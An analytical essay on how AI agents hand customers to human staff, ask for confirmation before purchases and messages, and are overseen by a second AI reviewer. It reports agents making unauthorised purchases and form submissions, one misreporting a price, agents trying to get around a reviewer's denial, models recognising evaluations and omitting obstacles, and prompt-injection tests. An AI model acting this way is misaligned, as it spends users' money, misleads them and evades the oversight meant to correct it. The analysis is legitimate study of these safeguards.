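The handoff rate may still have risen. If Klarna made it easier to reach a person, more customers presumably did, even if the assistant did more work in total as Klarna grew. The published figures are consistent with this, but also with a flat rate and better staffing for existing handoffs. The episode is good evidence that Klarna misjudged how many people it needed, but it doesn't show whether its agent became less capable or whether customers rejected it.

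Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar misjudgement in July 2025, when it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts and conceded that it hadn't properly considered everything relevant when it decided that the jobs were unnecessary.

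Again, the company reversed a staffing decision. The bank and the union disagreed about the number of calls, and neither published the share of calls that the bot passed to representatives. Call volume can rise because a bot fails and people call back, or because more customers have problems that week. Calculating a handoff rate would have required tracking what happened to the calls the bot answered.

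### What customers and service managers report

Surveys can reach the customers whom resolution rates misclassify. Fin's guide cites a finding from the research firm Gartner that only 14% of customers felt self-service had fully resolved their issue, whereas sellers reported 65%. The 14% is not comparable with Fin's 76%. Gartner surveyed customers in December 2023, when few had used an agent built on a large language model, and asked about self-service in general, which includes searching a help page. A customer who reads an article and then phones counts as a failure of self-service without having talked to an AI agent.

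Gartner found in the same survey that 64% of customers would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. A customer who distrusts an AI agent may ask for a representative before the agent has tried to help. However, this is a stated preference, and people who dislike the idea of an AI agent may still accept a correct answer from one outside business hours.

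In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells survey software, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the failure rate for other uses of AI. About four in five therefore got some benefit, which is roughly in line with the sellers' averages.

However, a customer can get some benefit from an agent without having their problem solved, for example by learning which department to call. Qualtrics also counted people, each with several conversations to look back on, while Intercom counts conversations. Neither survey shows whether handoffs are rising or falling, which would require asking similar customers the same question in different years.

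Service managers report fewer job cuts than one might expect from the resolution rates. In a Gartner survey from autumn 2025, only about one in five said they had reduced staff because of AI. More often, staffing had stayed stable while the department served more customers. Sellers give similar accounts. Adams said in 2024 that many of Fin's customers had "basically paused hiring", and Fergal Reid, who leads Intercom's AI group, told Anthropic that businesses that adopt Fin give staff more demanding work instead of laying them off.

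### Laws that guarantee access to a person

Some governments limit companies' freedom to choose how many customers reach a representative. Spain passed a customer-service law in December 2025 that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and water. These companies may not rely on automated answering alone, and a customer who phones and asks for a person should normally get one within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so there are no results yet.

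US senators from both parties introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The requirement that the person be in the United States reflects a concern about jobs moving abroad that is older than AI agents.

Such rules put a floor under the handoff rate. If 15% of customers ask for a person whatever the agent offers, and the company has to comply, the rate can't fall below 15% however good the agent becomes. The floor can change, because customers who have had good experiences with agents may stop asking for a person, and customers who learn of a new right may ask more often.

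A law of this kind can also raise the handoff rate at a company whose agent hasn't changed, because customers who used to give up looking for a person now reach one.

The change would barely affect Fin's published average. If customers ask for a person immediately in 150 of 1,000 conversations and Fin resolves 76% of the other 850, or 646, Intercom would report a resolution rate of 76%, because the denominator it has used since July 2026 leaves out the 150. The automation rate would be about 65%, and at least 15% of the customers would have reached a representative. To check whether companies were complying, a regulator would need the number of requests for a person and the number of transfers that followed.

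### Call-center employment as a separate check

Employment figures are useful because they don't come from companies that sell AI agents. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave their jobs find other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

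Employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centers. The industry association there reports that about 60,000 workers were added in 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*). Both figures can be true, because companies in rich countries may be closing call centers and moving the remaining work to cheaper places, and the association also counts firms that do other office work for foreign clients, such as bookkeeping. The association also has an interest in showing that the industry is healthy.

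Fin's customers are a small part of the world's call centers, and many others still have no AI agent or use one only for simple questions. This helps explain why the decline is only 5.3% although Fin's resolution rate has more than tripled. Even if every company had an AI agent, employment would not follow the handoff rate closely, because representatives' work also depends on how many customers make contact and how long each conversation with a representative takes.

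The average time representatives spend on each case probably rises as AI agents improve, because the agents take the easy questions first. If 60 of every 100 customers reach a representative and each conversation lasts 8 minutes, the company needs 480 minutes of representatives' time. If only 40 reach a representative but each conversation lasts 12 minutes, the company still needs 480 minutes, so it needs as many staff as before even though the handoff rate has fallen by a third.

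Employment can also fall with no change in handoffs, for instance when a company lets customers wait longer or fixes the fault that made them call. Some of the remaining employees no longer take handoffs, like those at Intercom who write help articles for Fin. Employment data may also omit workers such as Klarna's on-demand representatives. Measuring the handoff rate requires counting conversations.

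## Confirmation prompts before purchases, messages and form submissions

A customer-service agent that gets stuck can pass the customer to a representative, but a browser agent can usually turn only to its own user, so its developer has to decide which steps are worth interrupting that person for. When OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it published its rules for when the agent should ask for confirmation and a test of how often the agent followed them. It has since published similar test results for later models. These tests measure confirmation recall, the share of steps requiring confirmation at which the agent asked. They don't measure how many prompts people see in real use.

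### How Operator sorted actions

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, distinguishes between tasks, which are what the user wants done, and actions, which are the steps the agent takes to do them. If the task is buying shoes, the actions include searching for them, going to the checkout and placing the order. OpenAI rated both tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or other people, and by how easy a bad outcome would be to reverse.

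OpenAI's Operator could search for shoes without asking, but it had to ask before buying them, because the wrong pair would waste the user's money and cause trouble. It also had to ask before sending emails or deleting calendar events. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks that seemed too risky even with the user's approval, including buying or selling stocks, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. On email and other sensitive sites, OpenAI added watch mode, which paused the agent when the user stopped watching.

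Refusals affect how many confirmation prompts people see. In a test with artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI later reported that Operator's original model had a needless refusal rate of 30% in a test of agent tasks, compared with 13% for its May 2025 replacement. An agent that refuses fewer harmless purchases will reach more checkouts and so ask for more confirmations, even if its rules for asking stay the same.

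### Where the prompt falls in a purchase

The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gave the model. Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the passage on confirmations. Operator had to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as submitting a purchase, sending a message or making an appointment. It was instructed not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

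Suppose a user asks Operator to buy running shoes. Operator searches, compares options and fills the cart without asking for confirmation. If the shop requires a password or a CAPTCHA, Operator pauses for a takeover, in which the user controls the browser and completes that step. Operator then goes to the checkout, chooses a delivery option and fills in the address. It asks the user for confirmation before clicking the button that places the order.

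The user therefore gets one confirmation prompt for a job that may take dozens of actions. Asking this late limits interruptions and lets the user approve a specific order at a specific price. But the agent has already made every other choice by then, and the user has to spot an old address or an expensive delivery option among details that are mostly right. OpenAI's two published sample prompts also come late, one after Operator has drafted an email and the other after it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them.

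### Mistakes before and after safeguards

To see what the prompts had to prevent, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- It sent an email to the wrong person.
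- It removed labels from emails in bulk, in two separate tasks.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

The reminder cost nothing but could easily have done the most harm. A rule requiring confirmation only for payments would have missed it and three of the other four.

The sample is small. Even if the 100 tasks were typical of what users later requested, five serious mistakes would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 11%.

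OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. With its safeguards in place, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it.

OpenAI also estimated that confirmations had cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. It didn't explain the calculation, but the figure is suspiciously close to the recall. If Operator asks before 92% of risky steps and users reject every mistake it asks about, confirmations stop 92% of mistakes. To stop 90%, users would have to reject about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. If they rejected only half, the reduction would be 46%. The estimate is therefore plausible only if users are very attentive, unless OpenAI calculated it another way.

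Taken at face value, a 90% reduction would leave about 13 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, about 5 of them serious. That may be acceptable to someone who uses the agent once a week and checks what it did, but across a million tasks it would mean about 5,000 serious mistakes.

### Confirmation recall from Operator to GPT-5.5

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) reran the same confirmation test and reported recall of 94%, up from 92%. The new model prompted for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. With 607 tasks, each overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

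Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives recall as 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, 92.1% for o3 Operator and 90.8% for the original Operator. Both Operator scores are lower than before, by more than rounding could explain. OpenAI had probably changed the tasks or the scoring, though it didn't say so. ChatGPT agent scored three points below o3 Operator's earlier result, but only about one point below it on the July scores.

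OpenAI adds that 91.0% is too low, because a large fraction of the failures were "false negatives". This presumably means the agent asked for confirmation but the test failed to register it. If that was true of half the failures, the real recall would be about 95%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the older models' scores had the same problem, so the correction may not change how the models rank.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four later models but none of the earlier agents. By then, OpenAI had trained its models to follow a confirmation policy that it supplied in the system message and that it or a developer could rewrite. OpenAI didn't state how many tasks the test included.

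| Published | Model | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | | | | |
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| May 2025 | o3 Operator | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| **Scores published with ChatGPT agent** | | | | |
| July 2025 | Operator | 90.8% | Not given | Not given |
| July 2025 | o3 Operator | 92.1% | Not given | Not given |
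| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| **Scores published with GPT-5.5** | | | | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Only figures in the same block are comparable. Changes to the test could explain most of the rise, fall and second rise in recall down the whole column. There is little sign of a trend within the blocks. GPT-5.5 has the same general recall as GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the one low score is from a model built for coding.

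The 99.9% result for ChatGPT agent on high-stakes messages also suggests that the test had changed. If each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, a result that rounds to 99.9% requires at least 667 attempts. The entire original test was smaller than that, with about 30 tasks per category. OpenAI may have added tasks or run the same ones many times.

The models did much better on payments than on risky actions in general. A payment is probably easier to recognise because it comes with a price and a button, whereas moving a file may need approval depending on whose it is. GPT-5.5's 98% for high-stakes messages is the exception among recent scores for the most serious actions. It would mean that one such message in 50 went out without a prompt, but the two-point difference from GPT-5.4 Thinking may again be chance.

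Recall also depends on which steps the policy covers. If OpenAI stopped requiring approval for calendar changes, a model that often failed to ask about them would score higher, even though its users would see fewer prompts and more changes would go through unapproved. High recall therefore shows that an agent follows its policy, which may be strict or lax.

### Recall, false alarms and frequency

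An agent could reach 100% recall by asking before every click. To rule this out, one also needs its false-alarm rate, the share of steps not requiring confirmation at which it asked anyway. Confirmation frequency, the number of prompts users receive per task or per action in real use, depends on both rates and on what people ask the agent to do:

*Prompts = recall × steps that need confirmation + false-alarm rate × all other steps*

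Suppose 100 tasks contain 2,000 steps, of which 50 need confirmation. An agent with 92% recall and no false alarms sends 46 prompts. If it also asks at 2% of the other 1,950 steps, it sends another 39. Users then see 85 prompts, nearly half of them needless, although recall is still 92%. Because most steps are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can make an agent tiresome to use.

OpenAI's cards give no false-alarm rate for confirmations. The Operator card does give one for a different pause, which occurs when a monitor detects a possible prompt injection on a web page. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. If false alarms were evenly spread, about one in ten 30-screen tasks would be paused needlessly.

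Longer tasks lower the confirmation rate per action, and a different mix of tasks can lower the number of prompts per task, even if the agent doesn't change. In this invented example, the agent always asks for 92% of the confirmations it should (its recall) and never asks for an unnecessary one. Each purchase or message needs one confirmation, and research tasks need none.

| | Earlier month | Later month |
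|---|---|---|
| Purchases and messages | 50 | 25 |
| Research tasks | 50 | 75 |
| Steps that need confirmation | 50 | 25 |
| Confirmation recall | 92% | 92% |
| Prompts users see | 46 | 23 |
| Purchases and messages without a prompt | 4 | 2 |

The number of prompts per 100 tasks has halved only because users now ask for more research. The total can also mislead by rising while recall falls. If 80 of the 100 tasks were purchases or messages and recall were 80%, users would see 64 prompts, more than in either month of the example, but 16 purchases or messages would go through without a prompt.

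OpenAI's system cards report recall on test tasks, not how often agents ask for confirmation in real use, so they don't show whether someone using its agents in 2026 gets more or fewer prompts than an Operator user did in January 2025. Answering that would require counts of prompts and tasks from real use, broken down by task type. Data on how often users said no would also help, because if nearly everyone approves a prompt, it may be unnecessary or users may not be reading it.

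Reviewers' impressions are no substitute for measured confirmation rates. Willison remarked that Operator "asks users for confirmation a lot", but he was commenting on its instructions. A columnist who used the agent for a week complained of "constant pausing to ask for information" in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, but the example given was a login request. Counting every pause would have combined such requests with confirmation prompts.

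### Rules at Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broadly agree on which actions are risky but handle those actions differently. The table compares OpenAI's rules for Operator at its release with those in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) and the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the company's browser agent.

| Action | Operator | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude in Chrome |
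|---|---|---|---|
| Buying something | Ask | Ask | Prohibited |
| Sending a message | Ask | Ask | Depends on the mode |
| Deleting files or emails | Ask | Ask before changing files | Prohibited if permanent |
| Handling sensitive information | No general rule in the published extract | Ask before accessing health or financial records | Ask before entering it on a website |
| Creating an account | Ask, as part of managing accounts | Not listed | Prohibited |
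| Trading stocks | Refuse | Not listed separately from other financial transactions | Prohibited |

Google sells its model to developers, who build agents with it. Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and to ask about them when a developer instructs it to. A separate safety system checks the actions the model proposes and can block them or require confirmation. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, but allow it to come from "a developer or user", so the person who approves a payment may not be the one paying. The model card gives success rates on several browsing and phone benchmarks but no confirmation recall.

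Anthropic's agent has three approval modes. Under manual approval, the newer version of its side panel prompts the user before each action, although the user can allow all actions on a given website. An older version presents a plan, works within it once the user agrees, and prompts the user again before sensitive steps. Under automatic approval, Claude checks its own actions for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe, and asks the user only when needed. "Skip all approvals" removes both the prompts and the safety check.

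The choice of mode could change the number of prompts far more than any difference in recall. A task of 40 actions, about the size of a purchase, might bring one prompt from Operator, as many as 40 from Claude under manual approval, and none from Claude under automatic approval. Anthropic's guide at the beginning of August 2026 described the same three modes without naming a default. By the end of the month, automatic approval was the default in the newer side panel. People who never change the setting will approve fewer steps than they would under manual approval, but Anthropic doesn't state how many fewer in its guide.

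The difference from OpenAI and Google matters most for messages. Anthropic doesn't include sending a message among the actions that always need permission, so under automatic approval Claude may send one without asking if the action passes the safety check. The guide advises users to stay close, or to switch to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* also tells users to confirm before Claude handles any sensitive or high-risk task, so users have to remember a precaution that Operator's rules assigned to the agent.

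Anthropic is the strictest of the three on purchases. A ban on purchases avoids missed prompts, provided the agent obeys it, but the agent then can't complete the last step of shopping. Bans also lower confirmation frequency, because the agent stops before the step where it would ask.

The guide contradicts itself about the "Skip" mode. It says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information on a website. Only testing the product could show which statement is right.

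A prompt also protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists checkout as a step that needs the user's input. According to the entry, the agent may also ask for feedback and, in some cases, continue if none arrives. That may apply only to harmless questions, such as which of two hotels looks nicer. If it applied to confirmations, the agent could pass a recall test by asking and then act without approval.

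### The eggs and the false police tip

According to AARP, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported in February 2025 that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31. He had asked it to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery, according to his column in the NZ Herald. To let it search, he had logged in to grocery delivery services that had credit cards on file.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, Operator switched to Instacart, another delivery service, chose a dozen for $13.19 and placed the order. A tip and fees brought the total to just over $31. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card app alert.

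Fowler had walked away from the computer, but that didn't cause the failure, because Operator never sent a prompt. If Operator had followed its rule, it would have stopped at the last click until Fowler came back. The prompt might have shown the wrong total, though, because Operator afterwards misreported it as $19.68. Fowler would surely have refused anyway, having asked only for a search, but someone who did want eggs might have approved the order without knowing the real price.

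OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake, said it was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter confirmation requirements for transactions. Three months later it reported that o3 Operator had asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in its test. OpenAI had published no separate score for transactions in January, so it is unclear whether this was an improvement. If it was, the promised changes, the new model, or both may explain it.

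The other case happened during Anthropic's own testing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted a form there, indicating that it might know something about a case.

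The accounts don't mention a user. Claude was inventing its own tasks, so there was probably nobody to approve the form or notice that it was false. A confirmation rule would have helped little in such a run unless it also required Claude to stop when nobody could answer, as Copilot Studio's agents do.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), where submitting a sensitive form on a real website is one of four categories of unwanted behaviour. According to Fortune, in another case Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

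Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. For the false tip, this was partly luck, because the police site, not an Anthropic safeguard, labelled it as spam. The company said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

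## Confirmation rules set by developers and review by a second model

OpenAI trained one set of confirmation rules into the models behind its first browser agents. With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, it moved the rules into written instructions that developers can partly rewrite. A month later it introduced a second AI model that approves or blocks some actions in the user's place.

### Who can change the rules

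OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes two layers of rules, a platform policy that OpenAI writes for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a developer can add for a particular product. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise its own instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. A developer can therefore customise confirmations, and presumably drop some, but only where the platform policy allows it.

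| Who | What they could change in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The platform policy, quickly and for everyone |
| Developers building on the model | The confirmation policy for their own product, within the platform policy |
| ChatGPT users | Nothing yet, although the new training would let OpenAI offer them stricter rules |

If the platform policy allows it, one travel company could instruct its booking agent to ask for confirmation before every booking, while another could require it only for bookings above $200. The second company's customers would see fewer prompts, and a recall figure that OpenAI measured with its own default policy would not apply to either product.

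OpenAI says one advantage of the new arrangement is that it can correct a bad rule as soon as it finds one. After an incident like Operator's egg purchase, it could tighten the policy without training a new model. It could remove an unpopular confirmation prompt just as easily, so a confirmation rate measured one month may be out of date the next, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

Companies whose employees use the agents gained other controls in September 2026. Administrators can restrict the model to approved websites and desktop applications and manage its uploads and downloads, according to *GPT‑6 Astra*, an OpenAI page for business customers. If an administrator blocks a shopping site, the agent never reaches the checkout where it would ask for confirmation.

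### Needless questions as a fault

OpenAI also counts asking too often as a fault. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took conversations representative of recent ChatGPT use, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. Its labels for deceptive behaviour include "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which earlier OpenAI research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why a needless question is deceptive, but the reason may be that the model appears to cooperate while putting off work it could already do.

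The label applies to ordinary conversations, not specifically to agents at a checkout. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to detect models that have become worse, and it hasn't said that it trains agents to ask for fewer confirmations. But a company that objects to both needless questions and missing ones has to decide when a model should ask.

A simple calculation shows how the line moves. Let *p* be the chance that the user would object to a step, *L* the cost of taking the step wrongly, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

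*p × L > c*

If an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of attention and a wrong order costs $20 to fix, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 2.5%. If the developer gives needless questions twice the weight, the threshold rises to 5%. Users would have approved nearly all of the steps the agent no longer asks about, but they would have stopped between 2.5% and 5% of them.

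By the same reasoning, a model that understands its users better should ask less, because *p* is lower. A fixed rule such as "ask before every purchase" does not depend on *p*. The case for a fixed rule is that without one the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably estimate it badly.

GPT-5.4 showed the trade-off on health questions, where it asked users for much less context than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI found that the model's answers were more precise when the user had already given enough information, but that it was worse at asking when something might be missing.

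Developers can also reduce how much a question interrupts an agent's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a later model, describes a model that can ask a question in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when the decision is consequential. A count of pauses would miss the questions that don't stop the work, though the user may spend just as long answering them.

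### What a confirmation policy did for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2026) compares how often agents caused harm with and without a written confirmation policy. The agents worked in realistic office applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The policy, which applies by default, requires the agent to get approval for steps such as purchases and certain messages.

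The table shows the share of misaligned outcomes, meaning harmful results the user hadn't authorised, for Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes are relative to the rate without the policy.

| Outcome | Sol, without policy | Sol, with policy | Change | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | −57% | 3.4% | 3.0% | −12% |
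| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | −81% | 6.8% | 4.3% | −37% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | −38% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | −35% | 1.7% | 1.4% | −18% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | −77% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |

Overall, the policy prevented about 108 misaligned outcomes per 1,000 for Sol and about 4 for Astra. For transactions alone, it prevented about 306 per 1,000 for Sol and about 25 for Astra.

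Because the tasks were unusually hard, these rates can't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful, although Sol is easy to improve on. OpenAI had found in coding tests that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Sol's family, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 24.6% without the confirmation policy and 4.6% with it, almost as low as Astra's rate.

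### Whether better models need to ask less

The obvious explanation is that a better model makes fewer mistakes, so confirmation prompts have fewer to prevent. Astra had a lower rate of misaligned outcomes without the policy (3.4%) than Sol had with it (8.0%). Even without the policy, Astra had no cases of destructive actions or weakened security, so confirmations could not have reduced either in this test.

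The policy helped Astra most on payments, where it eliminated more than a third of the model's unauthorised transactions. Without the policy, Astra's rate was 6.8%, only slightly better than Sol's 7.4% with it, so adding the written rule reduced unauthorised transactions about as much as moving to a new generation of model. A company that dropped purchase confirmations because of Astra's low overall rate would be relying on an average that hides this benefit.

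Astra's overall improvement, from 3.4% to 3.0%, is too small to conclude much from. Each setup would need roughly 15,000 independent runs before a difference of that size was unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of runs.

Astra may also have asked questions in the setup without the policy. OpenAI trained it to take care over consequential actions, and according to its announcement, the model asks when the answer could change the outcome. If Astra often asked without a written rule, the small difference between the setups shows only that the rule added little to what the model had learned in training. Astra might do much worse if it never asked. The number of questions in each setup would help to settle this, but the table covers only outcomes.

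The test may also miss some of the mistakes that asking the user prevents. Since every task had a safe route, an agent could often succeed by reading the instructions and permissions more carefully. In real life, the agent sometimes needs information that only the user has, such as whether someone who wanted eggs will still want them once delivery fees have doubled the price. If more careful reading can solve most of the problems in a test, the measured benefit of confirmations will shrink as models become more careful, even if users still need them for decisions of this kind.

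Astra may also have done well partly because it recognised it was being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this when it had models redo real coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for Sol and 0.75% in the original work. These tasks were different from the office tasks, and more than nine in ten of Astra's runs showed no such sign, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its advantage. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

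Both the improvement and this difficulty continued with the next models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, which leaves the user unaware that help is needed. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when OpenAI was evaluating it.

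The evidence supports asking for confirmation less often before actions such as deletions, if the agent is as good as Astra and the test resembles the work the agent will do. It doesn't yet support asking less often before payments.

### How automated review works

Automated review changes who approves an action. OpenAI added its version, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026, and the documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sets out the process:

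1. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read certain files, edit some of them and run commands. Actions that the sandbox already allows go ahead without review.
2. When the agent needs to cross the boundary, it requests approval. It might need to edit a file elsewhere, reach a blocked network address, open a new website or use a connected app in a way that requires permission.
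3. Codex sends the request to a second AI agent, the reviewer, instead of the user. The reviewer receives the exact action and a shortened record of the conversation and the tools used, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If it denies the request, it gives its reasons, and Codex tells the first agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it has to stop and ask the user.
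5. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex ends the turn.

Suppose a user asks the agent to look up prices on a supplier's website and enter them in a spreadsheet. The agent can edit the spreadsheet without review if it is in an allowed folder, but opening the website for the first time requires review. The reviewer should approve the visit because the user named the supplier. If a hidden instruction on the page then leads the agent to try to send the company's customer list to an unfamiliar address, that request also goes to the reviewer, which should deny it. The agent can still finish the spreadsheet, possibly without asking the user anything.

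After a denial, users can approve that one action for a single retry. The reviewer checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. With manual approval, the user makes the final decision, so automated review has in some cases reduced the user's authority as well as the number of prompts.

A company can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and an individual user can set a local one, but the company's takes precedence. In May 2026 Codex still asked the user directly for permission to operate a desktop application. By September, according to OpenAI, its office-task product ChatGPT Work also included automated review of risky tool calls.

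### From 720 approvals to three

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, about one action in 14. With automated review, the second model approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

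The user thus went from giving 720 approvals to answering three questions, or one for every 3,333 actions. Some of the human involvement moved earlier, because people still decide where the sandbox ends and what the reviewer's policy allows, but they do so before they know what the agent will try to do.

The reviewer's high approval rate can't show whether it stopped the right actions. For that, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on invented dangerous cases:

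| Type of case | Share the reviewer denied |
|---|---|
| The agent goes further than it should, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection aimed at running hostile code, exposing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, also including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |

OpenAI's researchers say the result was lower for the wider set of prompt injections because most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny. They often agreed with the reviewer about these cases.

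The reviewer denied about 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats these denials as a measure of how much the reviewer interferes. Some of the denials may have been correct, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

If 10 of the 720 requests were dangerous, a reviewer with 90% recall would stop nine. That might well be better than a tired user could manage, but one dangerous action in 10,000 would still get through. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. They add that it checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't replace other forms of monitoring.

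The reported 200-fold drop in stops for human approval may not carry over to browser agents. A programmer's agent can do most of its work on files that nobody else uses yet, and in the example 93% of its actions stayed inside the sandbox. A browser agent has no equivalent safe area for sending an email or booking a hotel. More of its important steps would therefore need review, and the right decision would more often depend on a preference the user hadn't mentioned.

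### Automated review in computer use

OpenAI tested the agent and reviewer together on an internal computer-use safety benchmark, again made up of tasks chosen to elicit misbehaviour. It reports that adding Auto-review reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, a relative reduction of 80%, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, a relative reduction of 25%.

The benchmark also covered Anthropic's models without automated review. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 9.5%, about four times Astra's 2.4%. However, OpenAI ran all the models in a simplified research setup. OpenAI's users never use the version of Codex without confirmations, and the companies' safeguards differ, so the ranking may not hold for the finished products.

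Part of the improvement with Auto-review may come from asking people for confirmation. OpenAI credits only Auto-review in the table in its announcement, but its page for business customers attributes the better results to "additional confirmation and automated review". If the setup with Auto-review also included additional confirmation, the 80% reduction for Sol is an upper limit on what the reviewer achieved alone.

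A reviewer can stop a bad action only if the first agent accepts the decision. OpenAI tested this by starting agents immediately after a denial. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar request, while Astra never did. In a related test, where a warning came from the workplace software instead of the reviewer, Astra tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. These situations were mostly low-stakes, but the results suggest that an agent that respects its reviewer may not respect every other limit.

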